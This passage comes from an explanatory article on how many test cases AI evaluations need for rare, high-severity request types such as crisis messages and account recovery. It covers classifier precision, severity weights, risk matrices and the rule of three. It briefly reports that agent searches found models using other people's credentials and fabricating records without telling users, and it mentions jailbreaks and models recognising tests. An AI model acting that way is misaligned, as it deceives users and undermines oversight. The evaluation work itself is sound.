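or about one turn in 35,000. The search found nothing new. Under these assumptions, that excludes new misbehaviour above roughly 0.003% of turns, but anything rarer could still be there. On a service with a million requests a day, a failure just below the threshold would happen about 28 times a day.

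By the same rule, a random sample of 10,000 has a threshold of about 0.2%, four times the crisis slice's share of traffic. A new fault that spoiled every reply to a crisis message would produce about five failures in the sample, too few to meet the ten-appearance standard.

Testers can do better with a failure they already know about, because a grader can look for it specifically and count every instance. GPT-5.4 gave harmful replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 turns, so a sample of 700,000 turns should contain about 26. A sample of 10,000 should contain 0.37 on average, and about 69% of such samples would contain none. Testers would need roughly 81,000 random turns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

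Even a count of 26 would vary by about five from one sample to the next by chance alone, and the earlier models' samples were smaller, so the apparent improvement from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 could be noise. Grading errors also matter at these rates. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000 would raise the measured rate from a true 3.7 to 4.7.

The figure of 3.7 per 100,000 is the rate of replies that gave unsafe assistance in a filtered part of the traffic to one model. OpenAI separately estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, whatever the reply. Dividing the first figure by the second does not give the failure rate on crisis messages, because some of the unsafe replies may have followed messages without those signs.

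A random sample of 700,000 requests to the invented assistant would contain about 350 crisis messages, but it would take 70 times the company's budget. If the company only wants crisis cases, it can collect 300 with far fewer resources by searching for them.

Even at OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, according to the company's announcement. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore considers targeted tests better for rare, severe risks and says they are still necessary. It also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for such failures, changing the task after each attempt. OpenAI says these searches have found models using other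 people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

For future versions of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the skew to estimate how often it occurs in real use. OpenAI already has a tool for part of this, called LASER. Its *Safety Systems* page says LASER combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. Any such scheme depends on identifying these conversations before anyone has graded the replies.

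## Defining a rare slice and collecting its cases

The invented company has to decide what counts as a crisis message before it can search its logs for them. Sorting traffic by topic, which works for billing, works badly for dangerous requests because people bring up suicide while asking about an essay, a will or a prescription. It is more reliable to start with a harm and work back to the requests that could lead to it.

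OpenAI follows roughly that order in its mental health work, which it described in October 2025. It maps the types of potential harm, begins to measure them with evaluations, real conversations and user research, and has outside experts review its definitions. Then it changes the model or the product and measures again. It keeps the definitions in guides called *taxonomies*, which describe the sensitive conversations and what good and bad responses look like.

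A smaller company could do something similar in five steps:

1. Name the harm, such as a thief taking over a customer's account.
2. List every kind of request that could lead to it, whatever the topic.
3. Write rules for which requests belong in the slice, and have two people apply them to the same messages to see whether they agree.
4. Split the slice wherever the right response differs.
5. Collect cases for each part, from more than one source.

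### What counts as a crisis message

The crisis slice covers requests that could end with someone hurting or killing themselves after the assistant helped them do it or missed a chance to direct them to support. These include statements of intent, questions about lethal doses, goodbye letters, and remarks that sound alarming only in context.

The rules have to specify whether the company counts messages or people. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but 0.01% of messages do. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user figures are higher because one conversation in a week is enough to count someone, even if their other messages are ordinary.

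For suicide, the figures of 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages are also based on different definitions, because only the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A company that took 0.15% as its share of messages would make its crisis slice look three times as large.

Whoever applies the rules also needs to see the earlier messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes self-harm tests in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation can. Rules applied to each message alone would miss these cases.

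Some requests fit two slices. For example, a question about how many tablets are dangerous could belong to medication or to crisis language. OpenAI's categories overlap in the same way. Because the invented company puts each request in only one slice, it needs a rule for requests that fit two. A sensible rule is to put the request in the crisis slice if the conversation contains any sign of suicidal intent.

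### Splitting the slice by the right response

A slice can be too broad even when every message in it is about suicide. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had already rated for risk. The researchers, most of whom work for the company behind Ash, asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the model answered directly.

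Ash never directly answered the five questions rated high-risk, while GPT-5 answered them directly 34% of the time and GPT-5.1 79%. But Ash also directly answered very-low-risk questions, such as how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, only 5% of the time. The GPT models always answered those. Averaged over all 30 questions, Ash's rate was 11% and GPT-5's was 54%. These averages are not very useful, because a direct answer is right for some of the questions and dangerous for others.

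The invented company could split its crisis slice like this:

| Part of the crisis slice | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| User says they intend to kill themselves | Ask about their safety, give a crisis line, encourage contact with someone they trust |
| User asks about methods or doses and shows signs of intent | Withhold the information and respond to the distress |
| User describes self-harm without suicidal intent | Offer support without endorsing self-harm as a way to cope |
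| User mentions a past attempt, with no sign of current risk | Carry on the conversation and keep resources visible |
| User is worried about someone else | Explain how to help |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) scores self-harm cases separately depending on whether users expressed intent or asked for instructions. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of safe responses rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for instructions. A single combined score would not show that the October version still failed on 11% of the instruction cases, compared with 6.7% of the intent cases.

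Long conversations probably need their own part of the slice too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a 99.3% harmless rate on single messages about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout in only 60% of longer conversations with a simulated user. The two tests use different standards, so the gap is not purely due to length. The scores rose to 100% and 94% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app. The invented company should therefore test its assistant with the instructions and safeguards that its customers will get.

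### OpenAI's hard cases and the clinicians who graded them

For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI built a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to draw bad responses. An automated grader found the October version of GPT-5 compliant with the desired behaviour in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version. (The addendum gives the August version higher scores than 77% on both of its self-harm sets, so the two documents must be using different cases or standards.)

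Error rates on a challenge set like this don't represent ordinary traffic, but changes in them can be compared with changes in real use. Failures on the self-harm set fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. OpenAI estimates a 65% drop in real use, where it had also added other safeguards. On two similar sets, failures fell by 89% for psychosis, mania and delusions and by 94% for emotional reliance, compared with estimated drops of 65% and about 80% in real use. All three sets showed an improvement, as real use did, but two of them overstated its size.

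OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses. They found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o on 630 responses about self-harm and suicide. But the reviewers agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each rejected half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time. The measured failure rate therefore depends partly on who grades the responses.

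Reviewers agree more often when the question is narrower. Two psychologists working with Stamatis and colleagues judged whether each conversation contained a risk of suicide or self-harm and whether the chatbot had given crisis resources, and they agreed on 332 of 343 sessions (97%).

However, the narrow standard counted some arguably good responses as failures. In one such session, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact another person but gave no hotline. In another, it helped a user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later left a note of thanks. The company could use a clear rule like this for its failure ceiling and ask clinicians to grade response quality separately.

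Companies publish less about the size of their newer tests. Anthropic doesn't state how many self-harm conversations it ran, but the margin of error gives a clue. It reports 60% ± 14%. If that is a 95% interval, as in Anthropic's account of an earlier version of the test, the number of conversations is about

1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.14² ≈ 47.

Fifty conversations are enough to distinguish a 60% score from a 94% one, but too few to show whether the model's 60% is a real improvement on the 54% scored by its predecessor, Mythos 5.

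### Account recovery and the Instagram breach

In account recovery, the worst outcome is that the assistant hands an account to somebody else. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes how this happened on Instagram. An AI-assisted support tool emailed password reset links on request to people who were locked out of their accounts. The system did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account, so an attacker could have the link sent to their own address. The attacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

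Meta reported a total of 20,225 people in its Maine filing and dated the breach from April 17 to its discovery on May 31, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The total is an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the logins, as Meta explains in the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 users.

In account recovery, the dangerous requests were the few that gave an address with no connection to the account. Suppose these make up 5% of the invented assistant's recovery requests. Ten recovery cases drawn at random will then include none of them 60% of the time, and a system with Instagram's bug could pass all ten. If the bug lets every such request through, one test case with an unconnected address is enough to expose it.

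The company should therefore write separate cases for a registered address, an address the account has never used, an owner who has lost access to their old email, and a relative acting for someone who has died. The assistant should send a link in the first case and refuse in the second. The last two require another proof of identity or a member of staff.

Past traffic is a poor guide to how often attackers will make a request, because they repeat whatever works. SecurityWeek reported that some of the Instagram attackers shared videos and instructions. The attacks affected up to 20,225 accounts in 44 days, an average of up to 460 a day, through a kind of request that may have been very rare before.

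Meta says the bug was in "a separate code path" and the AI tool itself worked as intended. A test therefore has to check where the email went as well as what the assistant said, because "I've sent you a reset link" reads the same whoever receives the link. A simulated account system can also hide the problem if it rejects unknown addresses and the live one doesn't, so the company should run its real verification code on dummy accounts.

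No public information shows how Meta tested the tool or divided its test cases. The breach illustrates what an account-recovery slice should contain but is not evidence that too few tests caused it.

### Searching the logs for one message in 2,000

At a traffic share of 0.05%, the company would have to read about 600,000 random messages to find 300 crisis messages. Companies instead use a *classifier*, a program that labels each message as inside or outside the slice, and have people check the messages it flags. *Recall* is the share of real crisis messages that the classifier flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are real crisis messages.

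Take a million messages, 500 of them crisis messages, and a classifier with 90% recall. It finds 450. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, that adds 9,995 false alarms, so its precision is

450 / (450 + 9,995) = 4.3%.

The table shows how precision changes with the rate of false alarms.

| Other messages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision | Flagged messages to read for 300 real ones |
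|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 4.3% | about 6,960 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 31% | about 970 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 82% | about 370 |

When the slice is rare, a classifier that is right about 99% of ordinary messages still flags almost all false alarms, because there are so many ordinary messages. Even with a precision of 4.3%, it cuts the reading from 600,000 messages to about 7,000. On a mental-health app where 3% of messages belonged in the slice, the same classifier would have a precision of 74%.

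Skipping that reading would be a serious mistake, because it could make an unsafe assistant look fairly safe. Suppose the assistant fails on 40% of crisis messages and 2% of everything else, and only 4.3% of flagged messages are actually crisis messages. If the company treats every flagged message as part of its crisis slice, it will measure a failure rate of about 3.6% instead of 40%.

A stricter rule for flagging cases saves reviewing work but finds fewer real ones. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model search 20,000 real conversations four times, looking for sessions that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. For the first 10,000 conversations, psychologists reviewed every session flagged at least once and confirmed 45 of 276. For the second 10,000, they reviewed only sessions flagged at least three times and confirmed 35 of 68. The stricter rule raised precision from 16% to 51%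 and cut the reviewing by three quarters.

All three sessions in which a user at risk of self-harm got no crisis resources came from the first batch. The second batch had none, but the stricter rule might have filtered them out. (The batches also came from different months.)

### The messages a search misses

The cases a classifier misses usually differ from those it catches. If they were a random sample, a recall of 90% would do little damage. But a classifier easily catches a plain statement of intent and is more likely to miss a hint, a joke or a private code. One Ash user had set up symbols for self-harm and colours for the level of risk, and the safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in this code.

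Suppose 400 of the 500 crisis messages are explicit and 100 are indirect, and the classifier finds 396 of the explicit ones and 54 of the indirect ones. Its recall is still 90%. But if the assistant fails on 2% of explicit messages and 40% of indirect ones, its true failure rate is 9.6%, while its failure rate on the 450 messages the classifier found is 6.6%.

The error is worst when the assistant misreads the same messages as the classifier, but Ash often didn't. Psychologists confirmed 80 sessions that the safety classifier had missed, and in 77 of them Ash had given crisis resources, as it did for the user with the code. The 80 include only sessions that the second search caught. Nobody reviewed the conversations that neither system flagged, so Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound.

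Messages in languages other than English are also likely to be left out. A classifier trained mostly on English examples will recognize fewer of the ways people express despair in Hindi or Korean, and reviewers may discard flagged messages that they can't read. Anthropic tests single messages in seven languages, including those two, but reports one pooled score for self-harm, which could hide a weakness in one language.

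Reading a random sample of unflagged messages finds too few crisis messages to be a practical check. In the example, 50 crisis messages remain among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so someone who reads 1,000 has roughly a 5% chance of finding one. Starting from explicit messages and reading backwards through the same conversations is more productive, because people may have hinted at their state earlier. For each other language, the company can set a minimum number of cases and have clinicians who speak the language write or check them.

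### Where else cases can come from

Logs contain wording that no test writer would think of and that is hard for models to distinguish from real use. But the company needs its users' permission, and the users who give it may not be typical. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had opted in, and Anthropic has used conversations that people shared through a feedback button. Searching the logs also can't find kinds of requests that they don't contain.

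Experts can fill those gaps. For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic has policy experts write a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then plays that user. Security staff could write the unconnected-address case the same way before any attacker tried it. But experts' time is expensive, and their cases reflect what they expect people to say.

Synthetic cases, which a language model writes, cost much less. They can cover many combinations of age, language and situation. But they tend to be more explicit and tidier than real messages, and the model being evaluated may recognise them as tests.

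Past incidents and complaints provide cases of real harm. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds. Such cases are good for catching faults that return, but a test set made only of them will eventually produce almost no failures, as OpenAI's extremism prompts do.

The source of the cases can greatly change the result. The table gives the share of appropriate responses in three of Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm.

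| Model | Single synthetic messages with clear risk | Multi-turn test conversations | Real conversations, continued midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1, the oldest model, looks almost as good as the newer ones on synthetic messages, but it fails 64% of the time on real conversations, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5. The real-conversation test is deliberately hard because the model has to continue conversations that older models sometimes handled badly, as if it had written their replies itself. The test measures how well a model recovers from those replies, so the 64% is not an estimate of how often Opus 4.1 failed with users. The three tests differ in length and grading as well as in source.

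Results differ just as widely between published test sets, so a company that uses only one can miss harmful responses. In the runs by Stamatis and colleagues, all 2,000 of GPT-5.1's responses to one set's prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders were safe. But on ten prompts about self-harm and suicide from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, 44% of the model's responses were harmful.

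The invented company should use all four sources for its crisis cases and record where each case came from. If the assistant fails far more often on cases from the logs than on synthetic ones, the synthetic cases are probably too easy.

### Ten rewordings are not ten cases

Testers can easily turn one good case into ten by changing the name, the tone or the order of the sentences. These variants help check whether a response depends on the wording, but they add little information about the rest of the slice. If the assistant mishandles one in five kinds of crisis situation, ten cases from ten different situations have an 89% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the ten cases are rewordings of one situation, and the assistant passes or fails them all together, the chance is 20%.

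Similarly, running the same prompt many times gives a precise result for that prompt but very little information about others. In the test of 30 questions, GPT-5.1 answered directly in 13.7% of 600 runs on the six very-high-risk questions. Almost all of those direct answers came from one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time.

Simulated conversations can also come from the same scenario. Anthropic generates its 160 test conversations on covert influence campaigns from 16 scenarios, ten from each. If it builds its self-harm test the same way, the 50 or so conversations in that test come from only five scenarios. The invented company should label each case with the situation behind it, so that it can count situations as well as messages when deciding how many cases the slice needs.

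## Rating severity and irreversibility

Suppose the invented company has a new version that handles medication questions better and crisis messages worse. To decide whether to release it, the staff have to say how much worse one kind of failure is than another, or set a limit on one kind that applies regardless of how the version does on the others. They would all agree that a missed suicide threat is terrible and a clumsy summary is not, but that isn't enough to make this decision.

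### Turning a judgement into a number

The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide for businesses, bases severity on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can restore them to a position equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts only to the extent that it can do this, as when a customer gets a refund for a wrong fee. A death is irreversible even if compensation is paid.

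Asking staff to score each failure from 1 to 5 is easy, but it compresses large differences. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post. On a five-point scale, Americans rated the worst kind, child exploitation imagery, only 1.88 times as upsetting as the mildest, clickbait. They could also name any sum of money as a fine for the person who posted the content and as an amount for Facebook to spend on removing it. Measured that way, the worst kind was almost 15 times as severe as the mildest. In all eight countries, severity measured in money grew roughly exponentially from the mildest kind to the worst.

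The company can ask its staff about similar trade-offs, such as how many clumsy summaries they would accept to prevent one wrong dose. Suppose its clinicians, security staff and managers settle on severity weights of 1 for everyday requests, 3 for billing, 100 for medication questions, 300 for account recovery and 1,000 for crisis language. The weights are ratios, so one typical crisis failure counts as much as 1,000 everyday ones.

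The survey supports a steep scale, but not these numbers or even their order. Its respondents ranked financial harms, such as fraud, above self-harm content, while the company puts crisis language above account recovery. The company may still be right, because respondents were judging posts they might see, not a failure to help someone in danger. But it can't assume that its users share its ranking, because the severity ranking of self-injury depictions differed between countries by as much as 45 places out of 66. Respondents in different countries agreed more about the worst and mildest kinds of content.

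### Expected loss in the invented assistant

*Expected loss* is traffic share times failure rate times severity weight, summed over slices. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of everyday requests, 3% of account-recovery requests and 2% of requests in each of the other three slices. The table gives the result for a million requests.

| Slice | Failures | Severity weight | Expected loss | Share of total loss |
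|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 9,600 | 1 | 9,600 | 20% |
| Billing | 600 | 3 | 1,800 | 4% |
| Medication questions | 170 | 100 | 17,000 | 36% |
| Account recovery | 30 | 300 | 9,000 | 19% |
| Crisis language | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 21% |
| Total | 10,410 | | 47,400 | 100% |

Crisis language makes up 0.05% of traffic and about 0.1% of failures, but accounts for 21% of expected loss. Medication questions account for the largest share, although they are neither the most common requests nor the most dangerous.

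Everyday requests are 1,920 times as common as crisis messages, but the assistant fails twice as often on crisis messages. The two groups therefore contribute equally to the total loss when a crisis failure is weighted as 960 times as bad as an everyday one.

Expected loss also shows changes that are hard to see in the overall failure rate. If the failure rate on crisis messages rises from 2% to 40%, expected loss grows fivefold, from 47,400 to 237,400.

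If each slice has a single weight, all the failures in it still count the same. Suppose that in nine of the ten crisis failures the response omits a hotline number (severity 100 each), and in the tenth it describes a suicide method (severity 9,100). The average severity is 1,000. If a new version fails five times but describes a method in two of those cases, the failure rate halves while the loss rises from 10,000 to 18,500.

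Language models with similar error rates can differ in how often their errors are severe. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the errors of 21 models on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different proportions of severe errors.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level severity scale for assistants that take actions. An action's level depends on whether anyone can reverse it, whether it affects other people, and whether it gives someone new access. Handing an account to a thief would reach at least the second-highest level. In one experiment, a defence against malicious instructions cut the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs in the top two levels rose from one to three. Those numbers are too small to show that the defence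 made severe failures more likely, but the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase.

Three language models' ratings on the scale agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, all three rated the highest level, a chain of increasingly harmful actions, two levels too low. The company could have a model rate each failure and people check the worst ones, then use the average rating as the slice's weight.

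### Limits that other results can't offset

Suppose a new version raises the failure rate on crisis messages from 2% to 4% and cuts the rate on medication questions from 2% to 0.8%. Per million requests, the assistant fails ten more people in crisis and gives 102 fewer bad answers about medication. The crisis loss rises by 10,000 and the medication loss falls by 10,200, so expected loss falls slightly.

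If the weights are right and the company must choose between these two versions, the new one is marginally better. But the difference is only 200, and a slightly higher crisis weight would reverse it. The company could also fix the crisis fault before releasing anything. A limit anywhere between 2% and 4% on the failure rate for crisis messages would require this, however good the medication results were.

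OpenAI applies a similar rule to catastrophic risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, such as being able to give novices meaningful help with making known biological weapons, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, however useful the model is for other things. These thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how often it fails. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company can use the same kind of rule for harm to one person.

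The United Nations guide goes further and makes severity the dominant factor. It says that low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm lower priority. The guide describes the order in which a business should act when it can't do everything at once, and it says that businesses must still address the lesser harms. Applying that order literally to a test would assign every test case to crisis language until no failures remained, which might never happen.

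A ceiling rules out a version whose failure rate is just above the limit, but it doesn't help a company choose between two versions that both pass, even if one fails far less often. It also doesn't account for volume. If one request in 2,000 involves a crisis, a 2% ceiling allows ten crisis failures a day on a service with a million daily requests, and 100 on one with ten million. Setting a stricter ceiling for crisis language than for billing also still requires a judgement about severity.

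Expected loss is therefore better for comparing versions and planning work, especially where the company can compensate people for failures. A ceiling is easier to defend as a release condition when a failure could kill someone or do permanent damage, and when the company can wait for a fix. The invented company can use both by planning with expected loss and setting ceilings on the three dangerous slices.

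### Harm that no patch undoes

The weights already reflect whether anyone can undo the harm to one person, which is partly why a billing failure has such a low weight. Irreversibility also affects how much a company loses by testing too little. A company that misses a fault in testing may still catch it after release, when users complain or staff notice it.

Suppose the company takes 14 days to notice a crisis fault that its test missed. With a million requests a day, the number of failures in that time is

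1,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.02 × 14 = 140.

A patch can't undo any of them. In the same two weeks, the assistant makes 8,400 billing errors, but the company can find these in its records and refund the customers. Judging a missed billing test by the number of failures therefore overstates the harm, because the company can still repair most of it.

Dangerous failures can also take longer to notice. Customers check their bills, but someone who gets a bad reply in a crisis may never report it. The Instagram breach went on for 44 days before Meta discovered it. If the crisis fault took as long to discover, the 140 failures would become 440. Monitoring that caught it in one day would cut the number to ten. Good monitoring can therefore replace some testing even for permanent harm, though it would not prevent those ten failures.

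Some risk-rating systems treat permanence separately from severity. OpenAI lists "instantaneous or irremediable" as a separate criterion from "severe" when it chooses which capabilities to track most closely. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility, intended to complement severity ratings, not replace them. It also notes that people may remember a public message after its author deletes it. Recovering a stolen account has the same problem, because the thief may already have read everything in it.

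*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a chatbot's mistakes are recoverable because the user can notice the error and discard the answer, while an agent's actions have effects that outlast the conversation. A clumsy summary is recoverable in this way, but a wrong dose or a harmful reply to someone in crisis often isn't, because the person may act on it before anyone corrects it. The company should judge reversibility by what could happen to the user, whether or not the assistant has tools.

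If the crisis weight of 1,000 already reflects the permanence of death, the company also shouldn't multiply it by an extra factor for irreversibility, because that would count permanence twice. The delay changes only the number of failures.

### A driving test that dropped a rare danger

Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tried out risk-weighted test selection on software that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera. His protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), gives each slice a weight proportional to

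severity × exposure × overreliance ÷ detectability.

Severity is how bad it would be to miss the hazard, and exposure is how plausible the condition is where the car will drive. Overreliance is the risk that good average results make people trust the system too much. Detectability is how easily the system should cope with the condition, and harder conditions get higher weights. An image's score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to, plus an optional amount for signs such as poor image quality. Testers then take the highest-scoring images.

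Hüger started with 1,000 frames and could select 200 of them. GPT-5.5 suggested slices, which he reviewed and cut down to six. A frame can belong to several slices or to none. He set the weights by judgement, not from data. The table compares the 200 frames with the highest scores to 200 frames drawn at random.

| Slice | Weight | Frames available | In the random 200 | In the top-scoring 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
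| Pedestrian possibly hidden by a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 122 |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 166 |
| Glare | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dense crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 21 |

Hüger counts a frame as a critical failure if it belongs to at least one of these slices and the detector misses at least one pedestrian in it. He found that critical failures made up 98.5% of the top-scoring frames, 35.0% of the frames chosen by a simple hand-written rule, and 34.0% of the random frames.

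Most of that gap comes from how a critical failure is defined. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to no slice, so they can't count as critical failures however many pedestrians the detector misses. A random selection could therefore reach only about 37% on average, and 34.0% is close to that limit. The detector did badly in both selections, missing 95.5% of pedestrians in the random frames and 87.3% in the top-scoring ones. The experiment shows that selecting by score puts the budget into the chosen slices, but not that the detector fails more often there. Hüger warns against reading the figure as a measure of general performance.

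The method also selected no frames with glare, one of the dangers it was meant to keep in the test set, although the random sample included one. Hüger gave glare a lower weight partly because it was infrequent in the 1,000 frames, so frequency still influenced the selection. A frame with only glare scores 0.11, while all 249 frames with small or distant pedestrians score at least 0.15, and there were only 200 places to fill.

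Night scenes had the opposite problem. They had the second-highest weight, and both available frames were selected, but two frames are only 1% of the set and too few to show much. Weighting can't make up for cases that nobody has collected. Hüger reports both gaps and suggests adding quotas for each slice.

The invented company could make the glare mistake with crisis language if staff lower its severity weight because such messages are rare. Traffic share is already a factor in expected loss, so this would count the rarity twice. To prevent this, the company can ask staff to assume the failure has already happened and then rate how bad it is.

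### How car makers rate hazards

Car makers have used severity and exposure ratings for years. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), part of the ISO 26262 safety standard, requires them to classify hazardous events that faulty electronics could cause. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, severity runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, and a third rating covers how easily the driver can control the situation. The three ratings determine a safety level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

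Rarity lowers the rating here too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces tables in which a potentially fatal hazard that the driver can hardly control gets a D if the situation arises on almost every drive, but only an A if most drivers meet it less than once a year. This is reasonable for a measure of total risk, because a rare situation gives a fault fewer chances to hurt anyone. Even in the rarest situation in those tables, such a hazard still gets an A and so keeps some special requirements, whereas glare dropped out of Hüger's test completely.

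The standard also leaves out how often a component fails, which the Volpe Center, part of the US Department of Transportation, lists among the standard's strengths. An AI company has a similar reason to leave failure rates out of its severity ratings, because it runs the test to measure those rates.

### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Many organisations rate frequency and severity on short scales and combine them in a *risk matrix*, a table that gives a priority for each combination. Some multiply the two scores. Krisper objects that such scores are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not the size of the differences. A severity of 4 is worse than 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example in which two risks with the same product could differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

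The invented company's slices illustrate the problem. The table ranks each slice from 1 to 5 for frequency and for severity, then compares the product of the two ranks with the slice's expected loss.

| Slice | Frequency × severity | Expected loss per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 5 × 1 = 5 | 9,600 |
| Billing | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1,800 |
| Medication questions | 3 × 3 = 9 | 17,000 |
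| Account recovery | 2 × 4 = 8 | 9,000 |
| Crisis language | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10,000 |

Billing has by far the smallest expected loss but ties for the second-highest score, while crisis language has the second-largest loss but ties for the lowest score. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) made the classic case against these tables. As Krisper recounts, Cox showed that they can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. The invented assistant's slices have this correlation, since the rarer a slice is, the worse its failures are.

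The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reasonably defends risk matrices as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first. It adds, however, that one matrix can cover different kinds of loss only if people can express them in common terms, such as money.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, uses written rules instead of multiplication to combine severity and likelihood into four levels. These rules conflict for a catastrophic but extremely unlikely harm, which counts as "High" because of its worst-case severity and as "Negligible" because of its low likelihood.

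The objection to multiplying scores applies only when they are ordinal. Krisper recommends multiplying impact by probability when both are real quantities, for which "twice as much" means something. Traffic shares and failure rates are such quantities, but severity weights are only if the company means them as ratios. Before using a weight of 1,000, staff should ask whether they would accept 1,000 more clumsy summaries to prevent one crisis failure. If they would also accept 100,000, the weight is too low.

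### Are the weights arbitrary?

Weights are judgements even when the company means them as ratios, and another group of sensible people would choose different ones. Leaving weights out is also a judgement, because it gives every failure a weight of 1, and hardly anyone believes that all failures are equally bad.

The company can also check which conclusions depend on the exact weight. With a crisis weight of 100 instead of 1,000, crisis language would make up 2.6% of expected loss, and with a weight of 10,000 it would make up 73%. Even 2.6% is about 50 times the slice's traffic share. People who disagree a hundredfold about the weight can therefore still agree that traffic share greatly understates the importance of crisis language. They would still disagree about by how much, and so, to some extent, about how many test cases it should get.

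## How many cases a rare slice needs

A *floor* is the minimum number of test cases a slice receives, regardless of its share of traffic. The floor depends on what the company wants to claim after the test, so people who disagree about severity weights can still agree on it. For crisis language, the company might want to claim that it would probably have noticed a 2% failure rate, that the failure rate is below a set limit, or that the new version is no worse than the old one. These claims require very different numbers of cases.

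### From a claim to a number

If the assistant fails on a fraction p of crisis messages, n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ can be at most 0.05, so n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). At a failure rate of 2%, that is 149 cases. (OpenAI's traffic study required ten appearances instead of one, since it was searching for misbehaviour that nobody had described yet.)

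The same equation gives the number for a ceiling. Suppose testers have run n cases without a failure and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. They can rule out any rate at which n passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, u, satisfies

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When u is small, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so

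u ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed any of their patients. With 300 clean cases the upper bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The approximation is poor for very small tests. With five clean cases it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

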